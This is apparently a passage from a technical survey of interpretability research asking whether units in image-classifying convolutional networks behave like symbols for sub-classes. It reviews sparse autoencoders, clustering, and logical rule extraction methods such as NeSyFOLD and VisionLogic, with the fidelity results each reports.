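The study used a layer of 2,048 channels near the end of Inception V3. The researchers split unit 35, which responded to both apples and sports images, into one direction for each. Three of the unit's top images showed net-like patterns, but this group was too small to keep. Unit 16 responded to elliptical shapes and gave only one direction. The researchers found that most of the units they analysed in this layer were polysemantic to some degree.

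Unit 1 responded to underwater pictures, which fell into two groups, scuba divers and general underwater scenes such as coral. With a larger grouping distance, the two groups merged into one, so the number of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. ImageNet has separate classes for coral reefs and scuba divers, so this unit combines output classes rather than dividing one.

Eight people saw images from one direction together with an image from another direction of the same unit, and always identified the odd one out. This shows that the groups look different, but the method had already selected images whose activations in the layer differed.

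The study also reports that the images in a group are much more similar to their concept vector than to the direction of the single unit. Part of this difference follows from the method. If all 2,048 units were equally active, the similarity between an image's activations and any single unit would be only 1/√2,048, or 0.02. The concept vector is an average over similar images, so it shares many active units with each of them and is bound to be closer.

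The same method could find directions for sub-classes. A researcher could take the top images of a unit that responds to all apples and check whether they split into whole and cut apples. A split would show that the layer distinguishes the two kinds, but each direction could combine up to 2,048 units.

### Can people understand directions better than units?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, compared single units with directions in experiments with 560 participants. They chose 80 units from 43 layers of a ResNet-50. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used a method called CRAFT to express the layer's activations as weighted sums of ten directions, with no negative weights. They kept the direction that was most often strongest for these images.

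Participants took a version of the prediction test described earlier, with nine high-activation and nine low-activation images as a guide to each unit or direction.

| Experiment | Single units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Low-activation photographs from similar classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Photographs combined with generated pictures | 74.1% | 80.0% |

Directions did better than single units in all three experiments. Their advantage grew with depth, so it was largest in the late layers, which are most relevant to the sub-class claim. The comparison somewhat favours directions, because the researchers picked the most prominent of ten directions for each unit but used the unit's own images as they were.

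The second experiment is close to the test for sub-classes proposed earlier, which compares images from the same output class. Colin and colleagues looked for low-activation images with the same ImageNet labels as the high-activation images, so that participants could not succeed just by recognising the class. Where they could not find enough such images, they used broader categories.

With this control, participants did much worse on single units in the last stage of the network. People may therefore have identified many of these units by class rather than by a feature within the class, which counts against the idea that the units mark clear sub-classes. This evidence is tentative because, over all layers, the difference between the first two experiments was not statistically significant, and many comparisons used categories broader than one class.

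Colin and colleagues also set each unit or direction to zero and measured how much the class score fell for the 300 images that activated it most. The score fell more for directions than for units in every stage but the first. This is expected if many units contribute to a class. If 100 units each add 0.06 to a score, removing one unit lowers the score by 0.06, but removing a direction that combines them all can lower it by up to 6. The result shows that the evidence for a class is spread over units, but it doesn't show that the network treats each direction as one thing.

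The researchers say their task measures the visual coherence of a set of images, and that people may group images correctly without understanding why they belong together.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns directions across a whole layer at once. It learns to rebuild the layer's activations from many more features than the layer has units. During training, a penalty keeps most of these features at or near zero. Researchers first used the method widely on language models and have since applied it to vision models.

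Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to the last stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network. The network had learned to sort aircraft pictures into 70 families, such as "Boeing 737", and was right on 92.2% of test pictures. Its last stage has 768 channels with 7 × 7 values each. The autoencoder converts the 768 values x at each position into 8,192 features z, and then converts those back into an estimate x̂:

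z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training reduces the squared error between x̂ and x, plus 0.01 times the average size of the features. The features reproduced 99.8% of the variation in the activations for test pictures.

Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that activated each feature most strongly and chose eight features that seemed easy to interpret. One responded mainly to the rear landing gear, and all of its top patches came from Boeing 737s. Another responded mainly to the struts between the wings of biplanes, and 98% of its top patches came from one family. A third responded to the windows of airliners in general. None of the eight responded to only one part of the aircraft, and the landing-gear feature also responded to engines.

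The landing-gear feature might separate Boeing 737s with their landing gear down from those with it retracted, a visible difference that the family labels do not record. Top patches cannot show whether it does, because they all come from pictures that activate the feature. The dataset also has labels for the variants within each family, which the network did not see during training. Comparing each feature with these variants would directly test whether the features match known sub-classes.

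Sharma removed the chosen features one at a time and found little effect on the network's output. Setting a feature to zero at all 49 positions lowered the score of the correct class by 0.098 on average and never changed the predicted class. Blurring the picture around the feature's strongest patch lowered the score by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions, while blurring a random region of the same size changed 4.5% of them. The features therefore respond most strongly to parts of the picture that affect the prediction, but each one accounts for only a small part of the network's evidence. Blurring also removes everything else in the region, so the two drops in score are not directly comparable.

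This test follows earlier work. Sharma writes that Stevens and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to vision models in 2025 and argued that researchers should test a feature by changing it, not only by looking at the images that activate it most.

An autoencoder's features look more like symbols than a network's own units do, because the features are mostly inactive and numerous enough for many sub-classes to have their own. But the researcher chooses the sparsity penalty and the number of features. A feature that turns on only for cut apples would show that the layer contains a direction for cut apples, but not that any of the 768 channels stands for them.

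### Clusters as symbols

In *Searching for internal symbols underlying deep learning*, Lee and Vijayan use cluster centres as "symbols", rather than single units or directions. They define these centres as abstract codes of the network that people need not be able to recognise.

They used 200 training images from each of 78 ImageNet classes. To keep the background from affecting the result, they located the object in each image with a segmentation model. They divided the part of the layer's map that covered the object into a 3 × 3 grid and recorded the activations of all channels in each cell. In the last stage of ResNet-18, this gives nine vectors of 512 values per object. They discarded vectors with only low values, compressed the rest to three numbers each, and grouped them with a method that determines the number of clusters automatically, up to a maximum of 1,000.

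To test the symbols, they assigned each vector from a new picture to the nearest cluster centre, looked up how often that cluster had occurred with each class, and averaged the results over the picture's nine vectors. With 1,000 clusters, this predicted the correct class for about 80% of objects in the last stage of ResNet-18, compared with 47% one stage earlier and 22% in the first stage. Guessing would give 1.3%. Results for the last stage of ResNet-50, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 were similar. The clusters also predicted the networks' own classifications.

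One thousand clusters for 78 classes is about 13 per class, enough for each class to have several sub-classes. But the nine vectors come from different parts of an object, so the clusters for "tiger" might represent heads, legs and stripes instead of varieties of tiger. Lee and Vijayan compared the clusters only with class labels, which cannot distinguish parts from sub-classes. The number of clusters also reached the maximum they allowed in the last stage of every convolutional network they tested, so it reflects that limit rather than how many symbols the networks have.

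The clusters are discrete because the method assigns every vector to exactly one cluster, even a vector halfway between two centres. A threshold similarly makes any unit look two-valued. A stricter test would replace each vector with its cluster centre and run the rest of the network. If the classifications stayed the same, they would not depend on the differences within clusters, and the clusters would be closer to symbols that the network uses.

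Even then, the result would not show whether single units represent sub-classes. The clustering relies on distances between activation vectors, and rotating the vectors does not change these distances. The method would find the same groups in a layer where whole and cut apples each have their own unit and in a rotated layer where neither does. To connect a cluster with a unit, a researcher would have to show that the unit is active for the images in that cluster and inactive for the other images of the same class.

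## Turning units into logical rules

Rule extraction tests the idea of symbolic units more directly than the methods described so far. A researcher converts each unit's activation to "true" or "false" for each image, replaces the rest of the network with logical rules over these values, and measures how often the rules give the network's answer. They should nearly always do so if the units are close to two-valued and the network combines them logically, but should often give different answers if the network depends on exact activation levels or on hundreds of small contributions.

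The claim about sub-classes comes from this line of work. In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) extracted rules from several layers of a convolutional network. They called the units in the rules for the last convolutional layer symbolic because they reacted strongly to sets of similar images that divided output classes into sub-classes with distinct characteristics. They described this assessment as preliminary and qualitative. They also reported that the rules lost some information, particularly when the rules chained approximations of several layers.

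### From a map to a rule

In *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022) describe ERIC, which adds up the absolute values in a unit's map to get one number per image. The unit counts as true if this number is above the unit's average over the training images, and as false otherwise. A decision tree then learns to predict the network's answers from these true and false values. Each path from the root of the tree to an endpoint is a rule.

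Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, kept this general plan but changed most of the steps. They applied their method to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16:

1. Run the training images through the network and reduce each unit's map to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values.
2. Compute a threshold for each unit, 0.6 times the mean of these numbers plus 0.7 times their standard deviation.
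3. Make a table with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and enter 1 if the unit is above its threshold and 0 if not.
4. Give the table to a rule-learning program, FOLD-SE-M.
5. Name the units that appear in the rules after labelled concepts.

FOLD-SE-M learns general rules with exceptions, such as "it flies if it is a bird and not a penguin". It adds conditions to a rule until the rule covers many images of one class and few of the others, then learns exceptions for the images the rule still covers wrongly. One example rule in the paper assigns an image to class 2 if unit 54 is true, unit 3 is false and an exception does not apply. With names in place of unit numbers, the rule becomes "bathroom if bathtub and not bed", plus the exception.

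Reducing a unit to true or false loses no information if the unit takes only two values. Suppose a unit has the value 3 for a tenth of the training images and 0 for the rest. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.81, which separates the two values. But if a unit's values are spread evenly from 0 to 3, the threshold is about 1.5, and the rules treat 1.4 and 1.6 as opposites but 1.6 and 3 as the same.

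Low fidelity is therefore some evidence against two-valued units, but it can have other causes. Reducing a map to one number discards information about where in the image the unit is active, which VGG-16's fully connected layers can use. The rule learner also has a setting for the minimum number of images a rule must cover, so a rare sub-class may not get a rule. To isolate the effect of the thresholds, a researcher could train one decision tree on the original numbers and another on the true and false values.

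The names of the units are less reliable than the rules. NeSyFOLD takes the ten images with the highest value for a unit and computes how much of the unit's active regions each concept covers. The paper calls this score intersection over union, but the formula divides by the active area alone, so the score does not fall when a label is too broad.

If several concepts have similar scores, NeSyFOLD joins them into one name, as in "cabinets1 door1". The numbers distinguish units with the same name. "Cabinets1" and "cabinets2" might respond to two kinds of cabinet or be two copies of one detector. Padalkar and colleagues checked the names on correctly classified test images and accepted a name if even one of its concepts was visible in the active region. Longer names passed more often, as the researchers expected, so this check cannot show that a unit has one meaning.

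### How much the rules lose

Padalkar and colleagues tested their method on photographs of scenes and on German traffic signs. They measured the size of a rule set by the total number of conditions in its rules and did not report the number of rules. ERIC's code is proprietary, so its figures come from earlier papers with a similar setup.

| Classes | Network accuracy | ERIC accuracy | ERIC fidelity | ERIC conditions | NeSyFOLD accuracy | NeSyFOLD fidelity | NeSyFOLD conditions |
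|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 89% | 89% | 52 | 92% | 93% | 28 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 94% | 81% | 82% | 118 | 84% | 85% | 49 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 90% | not given | 127 | 92% | 94% | 26 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | 75% | not given | 176 | 79% | 83% | 60 |
| Five kinds of room | 85% | 63% | 65% | 171 | 64% | 67% | 131 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70% | 36% | 39% | 208 | 42% | 46% | 131 |
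| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% | 73% | 626 | 75% | 75% | 418 |

The rules reproduce 93% of the network's answers when there are two kinds of room, but fewer than half when there are ten. Guessing among ten would reproduce about 10%. The researchers suggest that thresholds discard more information when there are more classes because more units have to represent them.

The network was right on only 70% of the pictures of ten rooms, and the researchers learned those rules from just the 10% of pictures on which it was most confident. On traffic signs, the network was right 98% of the time and the rules 75%, so a weak network cannot explain that result. Reducing the network's units to true and false and replacing its head lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points.

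The researchers also retrained the networks with Elite BackProp, a method that rewards a fixed number of units per class for activating and penalises the others. On the ten rooms, the rules shrank from 84 units and 131 conditions to 36 units and 65 conditions, while fidelity rose from 46% to 49%. On the traffic signs, fidelity rose from 75% to 85%, though it varied a lot between runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, states that such training often makes rule sets more than 60% smaller without reducing accuracy or fidelity. The reduction exceeded 60% in five of the seven tasks, although accuracy and fidelity fell slightly in two of them.

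These improvements show that a network can learn units that suit logical rules. They are weaker evidence that ordinary classifiers learn such units, because Elite BackProp trains the network to have a few strongly active units per class.

### High fidelity without a clear meaning

Tests with few classes make units look less polysemantic than they are. Suppose a unit responds to both bathtubs and boats. In a dataset of bathrooms and bedrooms, the unit is true almost only for bathrooms, so the rule "bathroom if this unit is true" can have very high fidelity. Its response to boats would appear only if the dataset included harbours.

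Ngan and colleagues give a real example of high-fidelity rules that include a doubtful unit. They used Elite BackProp to train VGG-16 networks on three two-class tasks, then extracted rules with at most three conditions from the last convolutional layer.

| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of the rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female face | 93.0% | 87.3% | 91.1% |
| Fluid around the lungs or healthy | 95.4% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
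| COVID-19 or healthy | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

One of the COVID-19 rules required a unit called MC to be false. When the researchers compared X-rays with high and low values for MC, they found that the unit detected how grey the whole picture was. There is no medical reason to treat greyness as a sign of COVID-19. Greyness may have worked because the X-rays of COVID-19 patients and healthy people came from different collections, a risk the researchers had noted.

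In the networks that detect fluid around the lungs, the researchers also averaged the maps of the ten images with the highest values for each unit. For 66% of the units, the average did not show a clear anatomical region. The networks stayed accurate even after the researchers removed 60% to 70% of the units at random, so many units were not needed for the task.

The meaning of the units in the face rules is also uncertain. One unit, QE, was above its threshold for most men and below it for most women. The researchers compared the faces that gave QE its highest and lowest values and concluded that it responded to an angular jawbone. But it might respond to male faces in general, and the rules would have the same fidelity under either interpretation.

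### Two rules for one class

If units divide a class into sub-classes, the rules should contain alternatives with the same conclusion:

- apple if u1
- apple if u2 and not u3

Here u1 could respond to whole apples, u2 to cut fruit and u3 to citrus segments. The second rule would then identify cut apples, although none of its units represents cut apples alone. A rule set can therefore describe a sub-class even when no single unit represents that sub-class.

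Alternative rules can also appear without any sub-classes. Suppose u1 responds to all apples to varying degrees and is below its threshold for a fifth of them. The rule learner then searches for another unit that covers the remaining apples. The table compares the two cases for 80 whole apples and 20 cut ones, counting each apple under the first rule that fits it.

| | Apples under the first rule | Apples under the second rule |
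|---|---|---|
| The rules separate sub-classes | 80 whole, 0 cut | 0 whole, 20 cut |
| The second rule covers what the first missed | 64 whole, 16 cut | 16 whole, 4 cut |

Both rule sets classify every apple correctly, so fidelity cannot distinguish them. A researcher has to look at which images fall under each rule.

Some published rule sets must contain more than one rule for the same class. Ngan and colleagues show a decision tree for faces that tests four different units. Such a tree has at least five endpoints, so with only two classes, at least three endpoints must belong to the same class. One rule describes women with a round jawbone, shallow cheeks and a prominent brow ridge. But the researchers do not report whether the women under one rule look different from those under another.

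Padalkar and colleagues do not compare the images that satisfy different rules either. Their smallest rule sets have too few conditions to describe many sub-classes. After training with Elite BackProp, about seven conditions, or just over two per class, were enough to tell desert roads, forest roads and streets apart with 91% accuracy.

The named conditions are usually objects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* illustrates the method with the rule "bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow and no sink". Beds and pillows appear together in most bedrooms, so this rule describes the class as a whole. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's decision tree comes closer to splitting a class into sub-classes, since it gave 359 bags their own endpoint, but it used weighted sums rather than single units.

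### On/off units in an ImageNet classifier

A newer method, VisionLogic, extends the test to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the units that feed a network's final linear layer. In ResNet-50, these units are the pooled activations of the last convolutional layer, so the results are directly relevant to the claim.

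VisionLogic chooses each unit's threshold using the classifier head. For each class, it ranks the units by their contribution, w_ki a_i, to the class score, and finds the class in which a given unit ranks highest on average. It then takes the correctly classified images of that class for which this unit contributes more than any other. The unit's lowest activation among these images becomes its threshold. A unit that never contributes most has no usable threshold. In ResNet-50, 1,944 of the 2,048 units had one.

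The rule for a class lists every on/off pattern that its training images produce and joins them with OR. If some images activate units 1 and 2 and others activate units 2 and 3, the rule is "(1 AND 2) OR (2 AND 3)". The rule contains alternatives whenever two images produce different patterns, so the alternatives are not evidence of sub-classes.

Geng and colleagues note that exact rules can fit new images poorly, so they use a score to classify. For each class, they rank the units by how often each is active in the class's training images. For a new image, they consider only the classes whose ranked lists include all of its active units, and choose the class in which those units have the best average rank. For example, if the two active units rank 1st and 3rd for "jay" but 10th and 20th for "tray", the averages are 2 and 15, so they classify the image as "jay".

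They tested the method on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 80.9% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy of VisionLogic | 57.8% | 67.3% |
| Agreement with the network | 62.2% | 72.1% |
| Average number of conditions met per image | 9.5 | 33.8 |
| Average number of conditions listed per class | 567 | 825 |

Agreement of 62% across 1,000 classes is far above chance, so the on/off values carry much of the information that ResNet-50 uses. But they lose a great deal of it, and the method needs a graded ranking to reach 62%. For about 17% of the images, the list for the correct class was missing at least one active unit, so VisionLogic could not give the correct answer.

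The list for each class contained 567 units on average, or 29% of the units with a usable threshold. If a few sub-class units accounted for each class, the lists could be much shorter. But one training image is enough to put a unit on a class's list, so many of the 567 may be irrelevant to most images of the class.

### Testing what turns a unit on

VisionLogic also tests what makes a unit active by covering a region of the image with random noise and checking whether the unit switches from true to false. An algorithm searches for a small region that has this effect, then checks that the region alone, surrounded by noise, still turns the unit on. People look at such regions from several images and name what they have in common. This is stronger evidence than a grid of top images, because changing the picture shows which part the unit depends on. The method does not test whether the classification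 depends on the unit.

Some units in ResNet-50 stand for parts or shapes that several classes share. Unit 1878 responded to both foxes' ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. Unit 489 responded to beaks in several classes of bird, including jays and vultures. Units can also overlap, as units 1878 and 170 both responded to foxes' ears.

A unit for birds' heads was active whether the head faced forward or sideways, which is evidence against each view having its own unit, at least in this example. Other units responded to a whole church or a whole squirrel and stayed active when one part was covered. They ranked first for their class and were more specific to it, so they look more like units for a class than for one of its sub-classes. Geng and colleagues say that many images support their judgments, but they show only a few and do not report how common each type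 of unit is.

Some units also depended on where a feature appeared in the picture. The unit for a squirrel's tail switched off when the researchers moved the tail, but unit 170 stayed on when they moved the fox's ears.

Noise could turn units on even when the things they normally respond to were absent from the image. The researchers added random noise to images and took 1,000 that ResNet-50 then misclassified. In 921 of them, newly active units linked to other classes were enough to explain the error. A symbol should keep its meaning in a noisy image, and these units do not fully do so.

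### On/off patterns over a whole layer

Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, reduced each activation and each head weight to its sign, so that every image and every class becomes a list of signs, one per unit. They predicted the class whose list was most similar to the image's, and compared this with the same method using the original numbers.

| Network | Fidelity with original numbers | Fidelity with two values |
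|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 94.5% | 55.2% |
| DenseNet-201 | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 98.5% | 95.7% |

The layer is fully connected in VGG-16, while the other networks use the pooled activations of their last convolutional layer. The zeros are more likely due to the threshold than to ResNet units not being two-valued. After a rectifier, a unit's pooled average is above zero if the unit is active at even one position, so almost every unit can count as "on" for almost every image. EfficientNet uses an activation function that allows negative values. VisionLogic did much better on ResNet-50 with a separate threshold for each unit.

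Hirth and Hanika also trained networks to recognise 131 types of fruit and vegetable. They added fully connected layers, the last with only 16 units, and used an activation function with values from −1 to 1. With two-valued activations, the nearest-class method matched 99.6% of the answers of a ResNet-50 modified this way, and a decision tree matched 95.7%.

The rules here have high fidelity even though there is not one unit per meaning. Sixteen units are too few for each of the 131 classes to have its own unit, but they have 65,536 possible on/off patterns, more than enough for each class to have its own pattern. In a related network with 16 such units, half of the head weights were positive, so a typical unit supported about half of the classes. Other rules linked units to visible properties. In one, three units being off implied that the fruit was orange, but this was right only about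 54% of the time.

Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, describe such patterns with algebra. They call an on/off pattern a code and collect all the codes that occur for a class. The "neural ideal" of the class is the set of polynomials that equal zero for every one of these codes. Their simplest network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and outputs class 1 if exactly one of them is on. One hidden unit, x3, computes "x1 OR x2", and the other, x4, computes "x1 AND x2". Class 1 has two codes:

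| x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The polynomials 1 − x1 − x2, x1x2, 1 − x3 and x4 are zero for both codes and together define the class. They are equivalent to the rule that exactly one of x1 and x2 is on, x3 is on and x4 is off.

The two codes for class 1 differ only in their inputs, although they look like two sub-classes. Both hidden units have the same values in both rows, so the hidden layer has merged the two cases. A class can therefore have several codes even when no hidden unit separates them.

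The researchers prove that a network assigns an input to a class exactly when all the polynomials for that class are zero. The proof requires that no two classes share a code, which can fail when images from different classes switch on the same units at different strengths. They also trained a fully connected network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units on handwritten digits. From its last weights, they concluded that the classifier does not rely on any single hidden unit. The network's 80 hidden units have about 10^24 possible patterns, so the codes found for a digit may be little more than a list of that digit's training images.

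### A network built from sub-class units

Networks can also have sub-class units by design. Blazek and Lin (2020), in *A neural network model of perception and reasoning*, built "essence neural networks" without the usual step-by-step adjustment of all weights to reduce a loss. Their method first sorts the training images of each class into clusters, which they call subconcepts. It then constructs the network in three layers:

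1. Each unit in the first layer separates one subconcept from another.
2. Each unit in the second layer combines these comparisons to recognise one subconcept.
3. Each output unit combines the subconcepts of one class.

A network for handwritten digits had 60 subconcept units, an average of six per digit. It misclassified 2.73% of test images, compared with 1.62% for an ordinarily trained network of the same size. A larger version with convolutional layers in front did slightly better than its ordinary counterpart, with an error rate of 0.86% compared with 0.93%.

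Blazek and Lin then deleted the second-layer units one by one. The essence network stopped recognising one digit after another, while the ordinary network lost accuracy in no clear order. The ordinary network's units were therefore not organised by class in the same way. Both networks were small, however, and had no convolutional layers. The researchers measured accuracy for each digit as a whole, so the test does not show whether deleting one unit affects only one way of writing a digit.

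Even these units are not quite sub-class units in the sense of the claim, because the method constructs each one to separate its subconcept from those of other classes, but not from others of the same class. A unit built from cut apples would learn to stay off for oranges, but it could still turn on for whole apples.

Some networks in the study had large weights, which pushed every unit to 0 or 1, or to 0.5 in a tie. One of them learned to tell horizontal from vertical using only 56 pictures of straight stripes. It then classified shorter lines, diagonal lines and outlines of boxes without error, while an ordinary network was wrong on 7%, 32% and 33% of them, respectively. Two-valued units can therefore support rules that apply to new kinds of picture, at least in a very simple task.

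### Symbols defined by image regions

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, use "symbolic concept" for something other than a unit. In their work, a concept is a set of input parts, such as regions of an image, that affect the network's output jointly. For a set of regions S in an image x, the effect is

I(S | x) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} v(x_T)

Here v(x_T) is the network's score when only the regions in T are visible and a fixed value, such as an average, masks the rest. The sum runs over all subsets T of S, and |S| is the number of regions in S.

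Suppose an apple picture has two regions, the stem and the peel. The score is 0 with both masked, 1 with only the stem visible, 2 with only the peel visible, and 6 with both visible. The stem has an effect of 1 and the peel an effect of 2. Their joint effect is 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3, which disappears if either region is masked, like a logical AND. The three effects add up to the full score of 6.

The definition uses only the network's output, so the rotation described earlier would not change any effect. Finding such concepts is therefore not evidence for or against symbolic units.

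Effects that add up to the score are not evidence of concepts either, because the formula guarantees this for any function. Li and Zhang acknowledge that the effects might be only a mathematical transformation, and ran four tests on networks for images, tables of data and three-dimensional shapes:

- **Few concepts per input.** Only about 20 to 80 combinations had an effect of more than 5% of the largest one. Ten parts have 1,024 possible combinations.
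- **The same concepts in different inputs.** A list of 30 to 100 combinations usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the strong concepts found in examples of one class.
- **The same concepts in different networks.** When two networks learned the same task, 50% to 95% of one network's strong concepts also appeared in the other, and the strongest were the most likely to do so. For random combinations, the overlap was usually below 5%.
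- **A consistent effect on the class.** On average, more than 80% of a concept's strong effects within a class had the same sign. The lowest possible value is 50%.

Concepts became less consistent when the researchers added wrong labels or noise to the training data. When they coloured birds blue and backgrounds red, networks relied less on combinations of regions, because colour alone was enough. These results make it unlikely that the concepts are only an artefact of the formula.

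The method has several weaknesses. The effects depend on how the researcher divides the input and on what replaces the masked parts. Masking can produce pictures unlike any the network has seen. Images can be compared only if the same region shows the same part in each, which is easier for aligned faces than for apples in arbitrary positions. The image tasks had only two classes, such as faces with and without glasses. Li and Zhang say that they have no theoretical proof that such concepts emerge, and that it is still hard to call the concepts an essential explanation of a network.

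One of their datasets, a collection of finished tic-tac-toe games, does contain known sub-classes. Its positive class has eight, one for each winning line. The researchers examined lines such as the middle row separately and found that the same combination of squares usually had a similar effect in different games. So a combination of inputs can have a stable role within a sub-class, but these networks were fully connected and their inputs were squares on a board, not regions of a photograph.
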